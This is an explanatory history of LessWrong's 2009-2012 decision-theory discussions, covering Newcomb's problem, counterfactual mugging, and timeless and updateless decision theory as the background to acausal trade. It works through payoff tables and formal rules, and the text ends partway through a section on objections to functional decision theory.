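# How acausal trade was formulated in LessWrong's discussions of updateless decision theory, 2009 to 2012

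## The problems the discussion started from

Acausal trade is a supposed deal between agents who cannot affect or contact each other. Each agent does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. Nobody enforces the deal, and neither agent sees whether the other keeps it. The agents may even be in different possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone, whether or not they did.

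The idea took shape between March 2009 and the end of 2012 on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky started the forum in February 2009 with posts he had written for an earlier blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky had co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Edge's profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* gives his main concern as Friendly AI, the forum's name for a very powerful AI that pursues human values. The two people who did most to formulate acausal trade were Vladimir Nesov and Wei Dai, who had been posting on related questions to a mailing list since 1999. Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* came out in 2006, joined the forum's comment threads in August 2009.

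All of them argued by way of a small stock of puzzles, and later posts on the forum take those puzzles for granted.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed Newcomb's problem in 1969. Forum members knew it best from Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), where a superintelligence named Omega sets two boxes in front of a person. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only box B. Omega has put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the person would take box B alone, and its predictions have been correct on all 100 occasions so far. Omega flies away before the person chooses.

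Omega later became the forum's stock character, an honest and almost perfect predictor of other agents' choices. Posters used it to stipulate the background facts so that they could argue about what to do.

Causal decision theory (CDT), the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects, recommends taking both boxes, because nothing the person does now can change whether box B contains money. Let q be the probability that box B is full. Taking only box B has an expected value of $1,000,000 × q, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever q is. Yet people who reason this way get $1,000, while those who take only box B get $1,000,000.

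Suppose Omega is right with probability p, whichever choice the person makes. People who take box B alone average $1,000,000 × p, and people who take both average $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − p). Taking only box B yields more on average when p exceeds 0.5005, so the puzzle needs a predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. A causal decision theorist can accept this arithmetic and deny that it bears on the decision, because p describes how choices correlate with box contents across many people and doesn't give anyone influence over a box that Omega has already sealed.

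Yudkowsky quoted the best-known defence of this position, from James Joyce's *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. Joyce imagines Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. He argues that Rachel can admit she would have done better as the refusing type, and wish she had Irene's options, while still thinking that one should take the $1,000 whatever type one is. Yudkowsky answered that Omega rewards only the choice, however a person arrives at it, so all Rachel envies is a choice she could have made herself.

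Yudkowsky conceded that this criticism was not decisive, and it isn't, because Joyce's Rachel denies that the better option was ever open to her. His second argument carried more weight with people who wanted to build AI. Causal decision theorists agree that anyone who can commit to taking one box before Omega makes its prediction should do so, because the commitment then causes Omega to fill the box. An AI that can rewrite its own source code can easily make such commitments. If it follows causal decision theory and expects to meet Newcomb's problem, it will rewrite itself to take one box. The designer then has to ask what general rule such an AI would end up with, and whether one could write that rule down from the start.

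### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma replaces the sealed box with a second agent that has its own interests. Two players each choose, without communicating, to cooperate or to defect. Each pair in the table lists player 1's payoff first and player 2's second.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | (2, 2) | (−1, 3) |
| **Player 1 defects** | (3, −1) | (0, 0) |

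If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in either case, just as taking the second box was better by $1,000. Player 2 can reason the same way, so both defect and get 0, although they would each have got 2 by cooperating. "One-shot" means that they play only once, which removes the usual reason to cooperate, since there are no later rounds in which to reward or retaliate.

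The other calculation also carries over. If each player's move matches the other's with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p − (1 − p) on average and defecting is worth 3(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is greater than two thirds. That threshold depends on the numbers in the table. Writers can use quite different figures for the same game because the dilemma depends only on how each player ranks the four outcomes. For the same reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* treats the payoffs as ordinal.

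Yudkowsky thought that the traditional story about two arrested criminals spoils the Prisoner's Dilemma, because most people feel some sympathy or loyalty towards a confederate and so do not really prefer the outcome in which they betray him. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) he chose a partner nobody could sympathise with. Player 1 is humanity, or a Friendly AI acting for it. Player 2 is an unfriendly AI, a very powerful AI with other goals. This one is a paperclip maximizer, which values only the number of paperclips. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and a substance that can cure them can also be made into paperclips. Mutual cooperation saves two billion lives and yields two paperclips, while mutual defection saves one billion and yields one. If only humanity defects, it saves three billion lives and the maximizer gets no paperclips. If only the maximizer defects, it gets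 three paperclips and nobody is saved.

The two sides have never met before and never will again. The maximizer cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humanity has nothing to offer it or threaten it with. Even so, both sides rank mutual cooperation above mutual defection. When a commenter concluded that humanity should defect, Yudkowsky replied that he had not said he would defect. These characters reappear throughout the later discussion of acausal trade because they have no values in common but still stand to gain from each other's cooperation.

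### Superrationality and subjunctive reciprocity

Participants had read two earlier arguments for cooperating in a game like this. The older is by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who in *Metamagical Themas* (1985) called reasoners "superrational" if they are rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on without end. Such reasoners know that any valid argument must convince all of them, so they compare only the outcomes in which everybody makes the same move, and they cooperate.

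Hofstadter used a division problem to explain how the players' moves could be correlated without a causal link. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If the girl first writes 49 and then corrects her mistake, she changes what she expects the boy to get without changing his answer. Hofstadter held that the players' moves are correlated in the same way, even when the others' answers are already in sealed envelopes on the table.

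Hofstadter also tried the game on twenty friends, each of whom sent in one move to be played against the other nineteen. Universal cooperation would have paid $57 each and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while six cooperated and got $15 each. One defector, Sidney Nagel, followed the reasoning of CDT exactly. He thought his choice would not affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed. The six cooperators give Hofstadter's argument little support, since one had flipped a coin and another did not want to be named in print as a defector. The result shows how hard the argument is to apply, because a superrational player needs others who accept it too, and most of Hofstadter's friends, though clever, did not. The choices of twenty people cannot settle which move is rational.

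Drescher called his version subjunctive reciprocity in *Good and Real*. He holds that an agent can sensibly act for the sake of what *would* be true if it acted, even if the act does not cause it. An agent may therefore have reason to help others at its own expense, because if it did, others in a corresponding position would do the same.

Drescher's talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) imagines a deterministic universe and defines a property P of its total state a billion years ago. The state has P if the laws of physics lead from it to Drescher raising his right hand today. If he wants the past state to have had P, he can raise his hand and be sure that it did, even though he has not changed or caused anything in the past. Drescher treated Newcomb's problem as the same kind of case, but with money at stake.

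Drescher then argued that the person one helps need not be the person from whom one benefits, which is important for trade. My decision to help a stranger may correspond to some third person's decision to help me, and I still have that reason to help even if the third person never learns of it, or if I already know that I have received the benefit. He acknowledged that he offered intuitions and no formal theory of the "would be" relation, and that his argument for cooperation assumed, like Hofstadter's, that all the players are perfectly rational and know this about each other. As far as he knew, it was an open question whether anything similar holds for more limited reasoners.

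Both arguments thus apply to players who solve the same problem in the same way. They weaken as the players become less similar, though neither author could say by how much.

### Timeless decision theory, before publication

By 2009 Yudkowsky had a theory meant to turn such arguments into a general rule. The forum was discussing it as timeless decision theory (TDT), although he had not published it. He had written in 2008 that the write-up was growing into a small book and that he had shelved it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009), Dai saw "little hope" of it appearing soon and proposed an alternative, the beginning of updateless decision theory. A commenter on Dai's post asked the people who kept mentioning TDT what exactly they thought they were talking about.

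Yudkowsky gave a summary six days later in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). The core idea is that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision computation wherever that computation occurs, including in copies and simulations of the agent.

Yudkowsky's example was a pair of calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Suppose an observer knows the complete initial state of each machine but has not worked out the product. By the usual rules for causal diagrams, the remaining uncertainty about one display should be independent of the uncertainty about the other, because the observer already knows everything that feeds into them. But on learning that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, the observer concludes that the Venus calculator does too. Yudkowsky inferred that the diagram is missing a node for the unknown result of the abstract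 calculation, on which both displays depend. An agent's decision is also the result of a calculation. Timeless decision theory evaluates each option by setting that result and working out everything that depends on it, whereas causal decision theory sets only the agent's physical act.

In Newcomb's problem, Omega's prediction depends on the same calculation as the person's choice. Box B is therefore full if the result is set to "box B alone" and empty if it is set to "both boxes", so TDT takes box B alone. Against an exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only possible outcomes are (2, 2) and (0, 0), so TDT cooperates. Yudkowsky claims both results in his full paper, *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010).

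Exact copies are the easy case, and Yudkowsky listed harder ones that his summary left unfinished, including computations that are only uncertainly correlated and computations that reason about one another in the abstract without simulating each other exactly. One commenter soon found a case in which this gap puts a TDT program at a disadvantage. Omega runs a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. You submit one program, and all the other entrants are Omega's own TDT programs. If you submit a CDT program, it will defect. Each of Omega's programs assigns equal probability to facing another TDT program and facing yours. Its expected payoff is 2.5 from cooperating, since the other TDT programs will also cooperate, and 1 from defecting, since they will also defect. It therefore cooperates,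 and your program gets 6 when they meet. A TDT program in your program's place would have got 5.

Yudkowsky answered that he had designed the theory for dilemmas in which Omega responds directly to what an agent does, whereas these opponents respond to how the agent's decision depends on theirs. He also wondered whether TDT programs might adopt a policy of defecting against such an entrant to discourage people from submitting one. That would raise the problem of who acts first in a negotiation without communication, which he considered open.

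A participant in the thread under Dai's post illustrated the difficulty with a simple case. Omega asks two skilled people to each design an AI. The two AIs will play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's source code, and each designer will receive whatever their AI scores. Designers who would themselves defect in such a game have every reason to make their AIs defect too, even if that means writing a special exception into an otherwise timeless algorithm. The argument from similarity gives them no reason to do otherwise, because nothing guarantees that the two AIs are similar. A Friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer are even less alike. The problem was whether agents that differ and cannot interact could still make a deal.

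## Counterfactual mugging: paying for a gain in a world that did not happen

Five months before Dai's post, on 19 March 2009, Nesov described a case in which the two sides are clearly alike, because the same person is on both. In his *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega tells you that it decided to toss a fair coin and ask you for $100 if it landed tails. The coin landed tails, so Omega now asks you for the money. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on tails. Omega is honest and can work out what you would do in a situation that never arises. Nothing else depends on your answer.

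Nesov ruled out several ordinary reasons to pay. You first hear of the game after the coin toss, so you can't have given yourself a reason to pay the $100 by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if you refused. You will never meet Omega again, so you gain nothing from a reputation for paying. Nesov also stipulated that the coin lands the same way in almost all branches of reality. This was meant to block an appeal to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch, so that another version of you may really be collecting the $10,000. One commenter objected that such a coin isn't fair. Others answered that a coin is fair to you if you have no reason to expect one side more than the other, even if physics allowed only one result.

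| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You would pay on tails** | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| **You would refuse on tails** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once you know the coin landed tails, paying loses you $100 and refusing loses you nothing.

Everyone who pays Omega in counterfactual mugging loses $100, whereas people who take one box in Newcomb's problem get a million dollars. Nesov explained in the comments that he wanted a case where the decision he considered correct looks like losing. In other puzzles you can pretend that your choice determines the past, or the other player's move, and pick the best outcome, but doing that here leads you to keep your $100.

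### The argument for paying

The case that commenters made for paying comes down to four steps:

1. If Omega had offered you the bet before the toss, you should have committed yourself to paying on tails, because the commitment is worth $4,950 on average.
2. Omega's prediction depends on what you would do and not on whether you signed anything. A person who would pay without a commitment therefore does as well as a person who has made one.
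3. What you should do on tails cannot depend on whether Omega happened to tell you about the bet before the toss or after it.
4. So you should pay.

Hardly anyone denies the value of committing in advance to pay. LessWrong's current wiki article on the problem treats this as agreed and limits the dispute to people who made no commitment. The dispute is therefore about whether the timing of Omega's announcement matters.

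The commenter MBlume argued that it doesn't. If Omega instead told you that the coin had landed heads, and that you would have received $10,000 had it not predicted that you would refuse to pay on tails, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays. The only way to be that sort of person is to pay when the time comes. Another commenter replied that this appeal to regret would also justify bad bets. If the amounts were reversed, so that Omega offered $100 on heads to people who would pay $10,000 on tails, you would again wish on heads that you were a payer, even though the bet is worth −$4,950 before the toss and nobody should want it. The reason to pay in Nesov's case is that the bet has a positive expected value before the toss.

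MBlume then proposed that you should take any action to which your past self would have committed, given perfect knowledge and your present preferences. MBlume soon saw a flaw in this rule: a past self with perfect knowledge would have known that the coin would land tails and would have committed to refusing. Under the revised rule, "What would you do in situation X?" and "What would you like to commit to doing in X?" should be the same question for a rational agent. This avoids the flaw but does not specify how much the self who makes the commitment is supposed to know.

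Yudkowsky defended paying from the point of view of AI design, as he had defended taking one box. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging* he argued that an agent able to modify itself will rewrite itself to pay in situations like this, and he wasn't interested in decision theories that agents would abandon on reflection. This is a good reason for a programmer to build an AI that pays, but it applies less clearly to someone who has already lost the toss. One commenter calculated the difference. Before Omega turns up, a commitment to pay is worth $4,950 × p, where p is the chance that Omega ever will turn up, and this is positive however small p is. If Omega turns up before you have committed, paying costs you $100 at once, so the commitment is worth making only if the chance of another such offer is above about 2 per cent, and Nesov had set that chance at zero.

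Repetition makes paying much easier to accept. In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a repeated version that he got from Josh von Korff, a physics student. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The god gives a gold coin to travellers who would have given a beggar a penny. A traveller who gives away a penny today can expect a net gain over a long journey. However, a commenter on Nesov's post noted that the predictor does not look back at past behaviour. Refusing today therefore loses you money later only if the same reasoning will lead you to refuse again.

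### The case for refusing

You know that the coin landed tails, so nobody will receive the $10,000. Paying causes nothing good and, unlike taking one box in Newcomb's problem, isn't evidence of anything good either. The 0.5 in the calculation is a probability you held before you learned the result, and you now have every reason to give it up. A lottery ticket may be good value before the draw, but that is no reason to pay the same price for it once you know it has lost.

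People who argue against paying can agree that they would have committed before the toss to paying, but they deny that this binds them now. One of them argued in the thread under *Counterfactual Mugging* that Omega's game rewards a precommitment, but Omega is asking for a commitment, and the two should be calculated separately because you make them with different information.

The established decision theories recommend refusing to pay. CDT does so because paying causes only a loss. Evidential decision theory, which chooses the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome, recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but refusing here, because once you know that the coin landed tails, paying is no evidence that you will get $10,000. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives both verdicts and says that timeless decision theory's answer is apparently undefined.

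Some commenters argued that even someone who cares only about real money should pay. They suggested that Omega may make its prediction by running a simulation of you in which it announces that the coin landed tails. You can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation, and if you are the simulation, your paying causes the real you to get $10,000. One reply was that Omega need not simulate anyone, since it might only need to check which decision theory you follow. The suggestion also makes your answer depend on how many simulations Omega runs. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails and offers only $100 on heads, a bet that loses 50 cents on average. If the coin lands heads, it runs two simulations, which will both give the same answer. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be either simulation or the real person on tails. Paying then seems to be worth 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101,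 or $33, although you would have turned the bet down before the toss.

If we set simulations aside, the disagreement is about what you care about, as one comment in the thread came close to saying. If your prior (the weights you give to possible worlds before you observe anything) and your preferences cover only worlds in which the coin lands tails, you have no reason to pay, because the only reason to pay is that you value how things go if it lands heads. Someone who cares only about what actually happens makes no arithmetic mistake by refusing, and the four-step argument gives that person no reason to care about anything else.

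### Which probabilities to use

Even people who were ready to pay could not state the general rule they were following. On 20 July 2009 Yudkowsky included the problem, with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, in a post called *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*. He still believed that one should pay but admitted he had no general theory that gave this answer. He wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, then carry out that decision even though he did know. But he could not formally express how a choice made in one state of knowledge should depend on the choice one would make in another.

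Timeless decision theory treats Omega's prediction as depending on your decision, as in Newcomb's problem, which by itself favours paying. But the theory also takes into account that the coin landed tails, and on tails the prediction earns you nothing. The comparison is again between −$100 and nothing, so the theory recommends refusing.

MBlume responded to Yudkowsky's post within a day with *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, asking people who would pay where they get the 0.5. With a coin the answer seems obvious, because everyone starts at one half and stays there until Omega announces the result. MBlume replaced the coin with an urn holding a single marble. If the marble is red, Omega gives you 1,000 units of utility, but only if you would have paid on blue. If it is blue, Omega asks you for 1,000. You have spent years investigating the marble's colour, and your probability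 estimate has gone up and down. Omega can show you a chart of the prices in a prediction market on the question.

Because the stakes are equal, the bet is worth taking only if red is more likely than blue. Suppose you put the chance of red at 60 per cent last year and 40 per cent this morning. By last year's estimate, a policy of paying is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 1,000 = 200. By this morning's estimate it is worth −200, and now that Omega has told you the marble is blue, it is worth −1,000. The rule "decide as you would have wanted to beforehand" therefore needs to specify how long beforehand.

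One commenter recommended using the probability you believe now, which means refusing to pay in both the urn case and the coin case. Another recommended using the probability of each result given that Omega tossed the coin, ignoring what you learned afterwards, and compared this to how the law treats hindsight bias. That works well enough for the coin, but it does not settle which of your years of evidence about the marble you should ignore. A third commenter thought MBlume's example showed that people had tried out both answers and kept the one they would have wanted to commit to, rather than deriving their answer from a theory.

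The same difficulty had already come up in the original thread, where the commenter Caspian invented No-mega, who is as trustworthy as Omega but gives $10,000 to people who would have *refused* to pay Omega. No-mega offers you no choice. If the chance of meeting No-mega is p and the chance of meeting Omega is 1 − p, being a payer is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and being a refuser is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

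Defenders of paying pointed out that Nesov's problem stipulates that you have met Omega, while you have no evidence that No-mega exists. But you know you have met Omega only from observation, and the argument for paying requires you to disregard another observation, how the coin landed. A later commenter asked why one should disregard the coin and not the meeting. Another replied that one could disregard both and still pay, as long as worlds containing only Omega start out much more likely than worlds that also contain No-mega. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the decision to pay depend on a prior over predictors, which Nesov's problem doesn't specify.

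In August, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky acknowledged that Nesov and Dai might have used updateless decision theory to solve one of his open problems. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* had already sketched a program that pays in counterfactual mugging.

### An exchange between possible worlds

One commenter in the original thread described the puzzle as a deal with an alternate self. The commenter would obviously give up $100 if they could arrange with that self to get a few thousand dollars. Since they couldn't, they saw little reason to spend $100 on somebody who would be causally cut off forever. Nesov, who believed in paying, rejected this description. He answered that there is no alternate self and that "You can't trade with a fiction". He held that the payer makes a sacrifice in the real world because of their own preferences.

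Still, the puzzle is partly structured like a trade, because a loss in the world where the coin lands tails secures a gain in the world where it lands heads. The only link between these worlds is a prediction in one about what happens in the other.

Counterfactual mugging lacks a second party with interests of its own. The person who would collect the $10,000 is you, with the values you had before the toss. There is nothing to bargain over, because a single set of preferences can weigh the gain on heads against the loss on tails. The person who collects the money on heads also does nothing to earn it. Omega sets the price, makes the prediction and pays the reward itself, and its honesty guarantees the terms. Two agents with different values would have to do all of this themselves, as in LessWrong's later example of an unfriendly AI and the friendly AI that might have been built instead.

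Another commenter thought that counterfactual mugging was the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with two possible worlds in place of two cells. Someone replied that only one of the two prisoners has a difficult choice, because if the coin lands heads, you just wait to see whether Omega gives you the money.

### The symmetric version

Years later, Chris Leong and a forum member called Cousin_it independently devised a version that LessWrong's article calls the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. Omega tosses a coin, tells you how it landed and asks you for $100 whether it landed heads or tails. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

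You now have four possible policies, where a policy is a complete mapping from possible observations to actions.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Always pay** | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| **Pay only on heads** | −$100 | $10,000 |
| **Pay only on tails** | $10,000 | −$100 |
| **Never pay** | $0 | $0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between the you who sees heads and the you who sees tails. Whatever you would have done if the coin had landed the other way, refusing to pay leaves you $100 better off. But if you follow that reasoning in both cases you get nothing, while someone who always pays gets $9,900 however the coin lands.

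So it can't be right to ignore what you would have done in other possible worlds merely because those worlds are not real. Here the payer profits in the real world. A person who never pays is certain to do worse than one who always pays, and not just on average.

In Nesov's original problem, by contrast, the payer does better than the refuser on heads and worse on tails. You can consistently pay in the symmetric version and refuse in Nesov's if you will follow a policy of paying only when it leaves you better off in the world you are actually in. This restriction follows from caring only about what really happens, which was already the refuser's position, so it isn't made up to avoid the conclusion. The wiki article makes a similar distinction and calls Nesov's problem a "mixed-upside" case, since the benefits of paying go to other possible selves.

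The symmetric version will not persuade a causal decision theorist either. When you hear that the coin landed heads, what you would have done on tails is already fixed, and so is whether you get the $10,000, so you may as well keep your $100. Hofstadter's argument from similarity helps only if your decisions on heads and on tails match. They need not match, because you hear a different announcement in each case, and an agent can pay in response to one and refuse in response to the other. An agent can be sure of the $9,900 only if it chooses its answers to both announcements together.

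## Updateless decision theory: choosing a policy instead of an act

In the theory Wei Dai posted on 13 August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent chooses one act at a time. The new idea was to judge an act by everything that depends on it, including events in worlds that the agent knows it is not in. In February 2010 Dai found a case where this was not enough, and he changed the rule so that the agent chooses a whole policy, meaning all its answers together. Forum members call the two versions UDT1 and UDT1.1.

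### What depends on an output

Dai asked his readers to put themselves in the place of an AI's decision algorithm, S. S has access to its own source code, receives an input X (a string of bits containing all the AI's memories and sensory data), and must return an output string Y. The problem is to say what S should be, so "run S" does not answer it.

Dai began with what follows if S, given input X, returns Y rather than some other string Z. Any program that runs S on X as a subroutine will receive Y, which may change its later steps. The same applies to a program that runs a different subroutine, S′, which always gives the same output as S, because S′ will also return Y. Dai called such effects logical consequences. They can also arise if S′ returns only the first bit of S's output, or agrees with S on some inputs and not on others. In each case the two computations are logically dependent,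 which means that fixing the output of one fixes, or gives evidence about, the output of the other without causing it. Yudkowsky's calculators on Mars and Venus are related in the same way.

To apply this to the physical world, Dai treated the universe as a very large program that runs S inside it. The AI does not know which program describes its universe, so its designers give it a list of world-programs P1, P2, and so on. Each has an execution history (E1 for P1, E2 for P2), which is a complete record of what happens when the program runs. E is a list of these histories, one for each program, and a utility function U(E) measures how much the AI values that list.

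S also needs to know how likely each list is, given what it returns. Dai left this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which forms beliefs about how the world-programs would run if S returned Y. The probability it gives to the list E is P_Y(E). S then returns the output with the highest expected utility:

Y* = argmax over outputs Y of Σ P_Y(E) U(E), summing over all lists E

One reader asked how the choice of Y could affect this sum, when P_Y and U are both functions of E. Each output Y has its own probability distribution P_Y, so choosing a different Y changes the probabilities in the sum. For example, a history in which a good predictor foresaw payment is likely if S returns "pay" and unlikely if S returns "refuse". U is the same function in both calculations.

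### Why S does not update

The formula represents two kinds of uncertainty in different places. P_Y expresses logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts that an agent could in principle compute. Once Y is fixed, each world-program can run in only one way, so a reasoner who knew every mathematical fact would assign probability 1 to a single list of histories.

U represents uncertainty about which universe the AI inhabits. In the simplest case, the AI's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another, and U(E) is a weighted sum, w1 × u1(E1) + w2 × u2(E2) + ..., where u1(E1) is the value of the history E1 in the first world and w1 is that world's weight in the prior. The designers write these weights into S, and S's later observations do not change them.

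An ordinary Bayesian reasoner who observes X gives zero weight to every world that X rules out and rescales the remaining weights to add to one. S does not update its weights this way. It can ignore a world-program only if the program never runs S on input X and nothing in it depends logically on what S returns for X. Such a world adds the same amount to the sum whatever S returns.

If every world that X rules out meets both conditions, S acts just as an updating agent would. Dai's example is an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, S states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes out. The balls can come out in 3,628,800 orders, all with equal weight. Suppose the first ball is red. S's next prediction affects the score only in the 1,814,400 orders that begin with red, because in the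 others S receives a different input at that point. The second ball is also red in 806,400 of them, so the prediction with the best total score is 806,400 divided by 1,814,400, or 4/9. An updating agent would give the same answer by counting four red balls among the remaining nine, but S reaches it without revising a probability.

### The counterfactual mugging program

The two procedures give different answers when a world that X rules out contains a predictor. Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program that takes the result of the coin toss and starts the AI with a balance of $100. In his version, Omega asks for money on heads and pays out on tails, the reverse of Nesov's labels. On heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". On tails, it runs a routine called Omega_Predict to work out what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000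 if the answer is "give $100".

| What S returns on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Give $100"** | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| **Anything else** | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference is $4,950, the same as the value of being a payer in Nesov's version. An agent that updated on "heads" would ignore the tails column, compare losing $0 with losing $100, and refuse to pay. S includes the tails column because Omega_Predict's output in that world depends logically on what S returns for "heads", even though S never runs on "heads" there.

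The table assumes that Omega is always right. Suppose instead that Omega predicts payment with probability a if S pays and with probability b if S refuses. Paying is then worth 50 + 5,000a and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000b, so S pays if a exceeds b by more than one percentage point. Dai said only that the margin must be large enough. He did not write out Omega_Predict, the routine that S must understand well enough to see that there is any margin.

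Yudkowsky congratulated Dai in the comments but called the rule "a huge bullet to bite". His example involves a coin toss and no predictor. On tails, you wake in a red room. On heads, one copy of you wakes in a red room and a googolplex of copies, an unimaginably large number, wake in green ones. If you see red and regard yourself as a randomly chosen copy, you will be practically certain of tails, because on heads almost every copy sees green. But S's output on seeing red affects exactly one copy in each world, and the worlds have equal weight, so S bets as if the chance of tails were still one half. Yudkowsky did not yet know how to interpret this as a belief about the coin. The weights in U determine how S acts, and it may be a mistake to read them as S's beliefs.

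### The name and the credit

Dai's original post did not name the theory. In the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky referred to Dai's "updateless" decision theory, and others adopted the name. For a time people also called it "Dai's decision theory" or "Nesov-Dai decision theory". One participant, following a suggestion of Yudkowsky's, proposed using TDT for a theory that chooses an action in each state of knowledge and UDT for one that chooses a whole strategy, or policy. The same participant thought this definition made UDT rather uninformative. UDT is reflectively consistent almost by definition, meaning that an agent which follows it has no reason to replace it, but it provides no method for finding the best strategy.

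Dai credited Nesov with solving counterfactual mugging without updating, and said he had only understood the solution and restated it more clearly. Nesov replied that he had been talking about the approach for months. He saw it as ordinary expected value maximization, applied to an agent's whole strategy or source code, while others applied it to single decisions.

Others had also come close. Drescher pointed to a case in *Good and Real* where someone should give up $1,000 even though they can work out that the large box is empty, and said that he too had argued for keeping the original probabilities of the coin toss. Another commenter had noticed the rule with a colleague about four months before Nesov posted it, but they had not published it, partly because it did not deal with logical uncertainty. Dai had sent a similar idea to a mailing list in 2001, when he thought it so alien that probably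 nobody could practise it. These near-discoveries suggest that the idea comes naturally to people who think about these puzzles. They are weaker evidence that it is right, since all of these people already wanted a theory that recommends cooperating with predictors.

### Two copies that need to choose differently

When Dai explained how UDT1 handled various problems, he often spoke as if S looked for the best function from inputs to outputs and then returned the output that function gave for its input. But his formula looks only for the best output for the input S has received. He had assumed that this would still produce the best function, because S accounts for the logical dependence between different runs of itself. In *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy* (February 2010), he gave an apparent counterexample.

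Two copies of an agent each receive a number, 1 or 2, and each must return A or B without communicating. Each copy gets $10 if their letters differ and nothing if they match. Both copies want to maximize the total.

Copy 1 has to estimate what copy 2 will do. If it assumes that their letters will match because they run the same code, it expects to get nothing whether it chooses A or B. If it treats copy 2's letter as random, it expects an average total of $10 for the two copies with either choice. Either way, it has no reason to prefer one letter over the other. If S settles ties by taking the first option in alphabetical order, both copies return A and get nothing.

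Dai's repair was to have S evaluate policies. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, set out both versions in a common notation, in which the mathematical intuition is a function M. For UDT1 this function takes an input, an output and a list of histories. For UDT1.1 it takes a policy f and a list of histories, and M(f,E) is the probability that the world-programs run as E describes if S follows f. The corrected rule is:

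f* = argmax over policies f of Σ M(f,E) U(E), summing over all lists E

Given input X, S returns f*(X), the output that the best policy assigns to X. The numbered copies have four policies to compare. "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" each earn $20 in total, and the two policies that give both copies the same letter earn nothing. The best policies are still tied, but the tie no longer does any harm because both copies run the same calculation and break the tie in the same way. They therefore choose the same policy, and each outputs the letter for its own number.

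As McAllister notes, the search for f* uses no input. An agent could in principle run the search once, before observing anything, and afterwards only look up its answers. In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, the search would return the policy of always paying.

Not everyone agreed that UDT1 had failed. One forum member gave UDT1 a mathematical intuition by which copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will return B, and copy 2 assumes that copy 1 will return A. Each then does best by returning the letter the other expects, and together they earn $20. Another member called this cheating because it builds the answer into the intuition. The reply was that the example only had to prove that a successful UDT1 agent exists. It does prove that, but it doesn't help a designer find the right intuition for other problems.

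Copies with the same goal can also get a poor result if they start from an unhelpful intuition. Suppose both get $100 if both return A, $200 if both return B, and nothing if they differ. If each expects the other to return A, each does best by returning A, and they get $100 instead of $200. Comparing whole policies avoids this.

The number of policies grows very quickly with the number of observations. An agent that makes ten yes-or-no observations can receive 1,024 different inputs. With two possible outputs for each input, it must compare 2 to the power of 1,024 policies, a number with 309 digits. No shortcut works in every world, because in some worlds one policy could in principle do well and all the others badly. Dai said he used brute-force search for simplicity and expected a real AI to do something cleverer.

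### When the best policy is bad for the agent who follows it

A policy that is best by the prior may require an act that the agent can see will hurt it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this objection to functional decision theory, a later relative of UDT that Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares. In his example, a demon has predicted your choice and you can see a million dollars in the box on the right. You could take the other box as well and leave with more. Under the theory, you should not, because if it recommended taking both, the demon would probably have foreseen this and left the right-hand box empty. Schwarz objects that you know the box is full, yet this knowledge is irrelevant under the theory.

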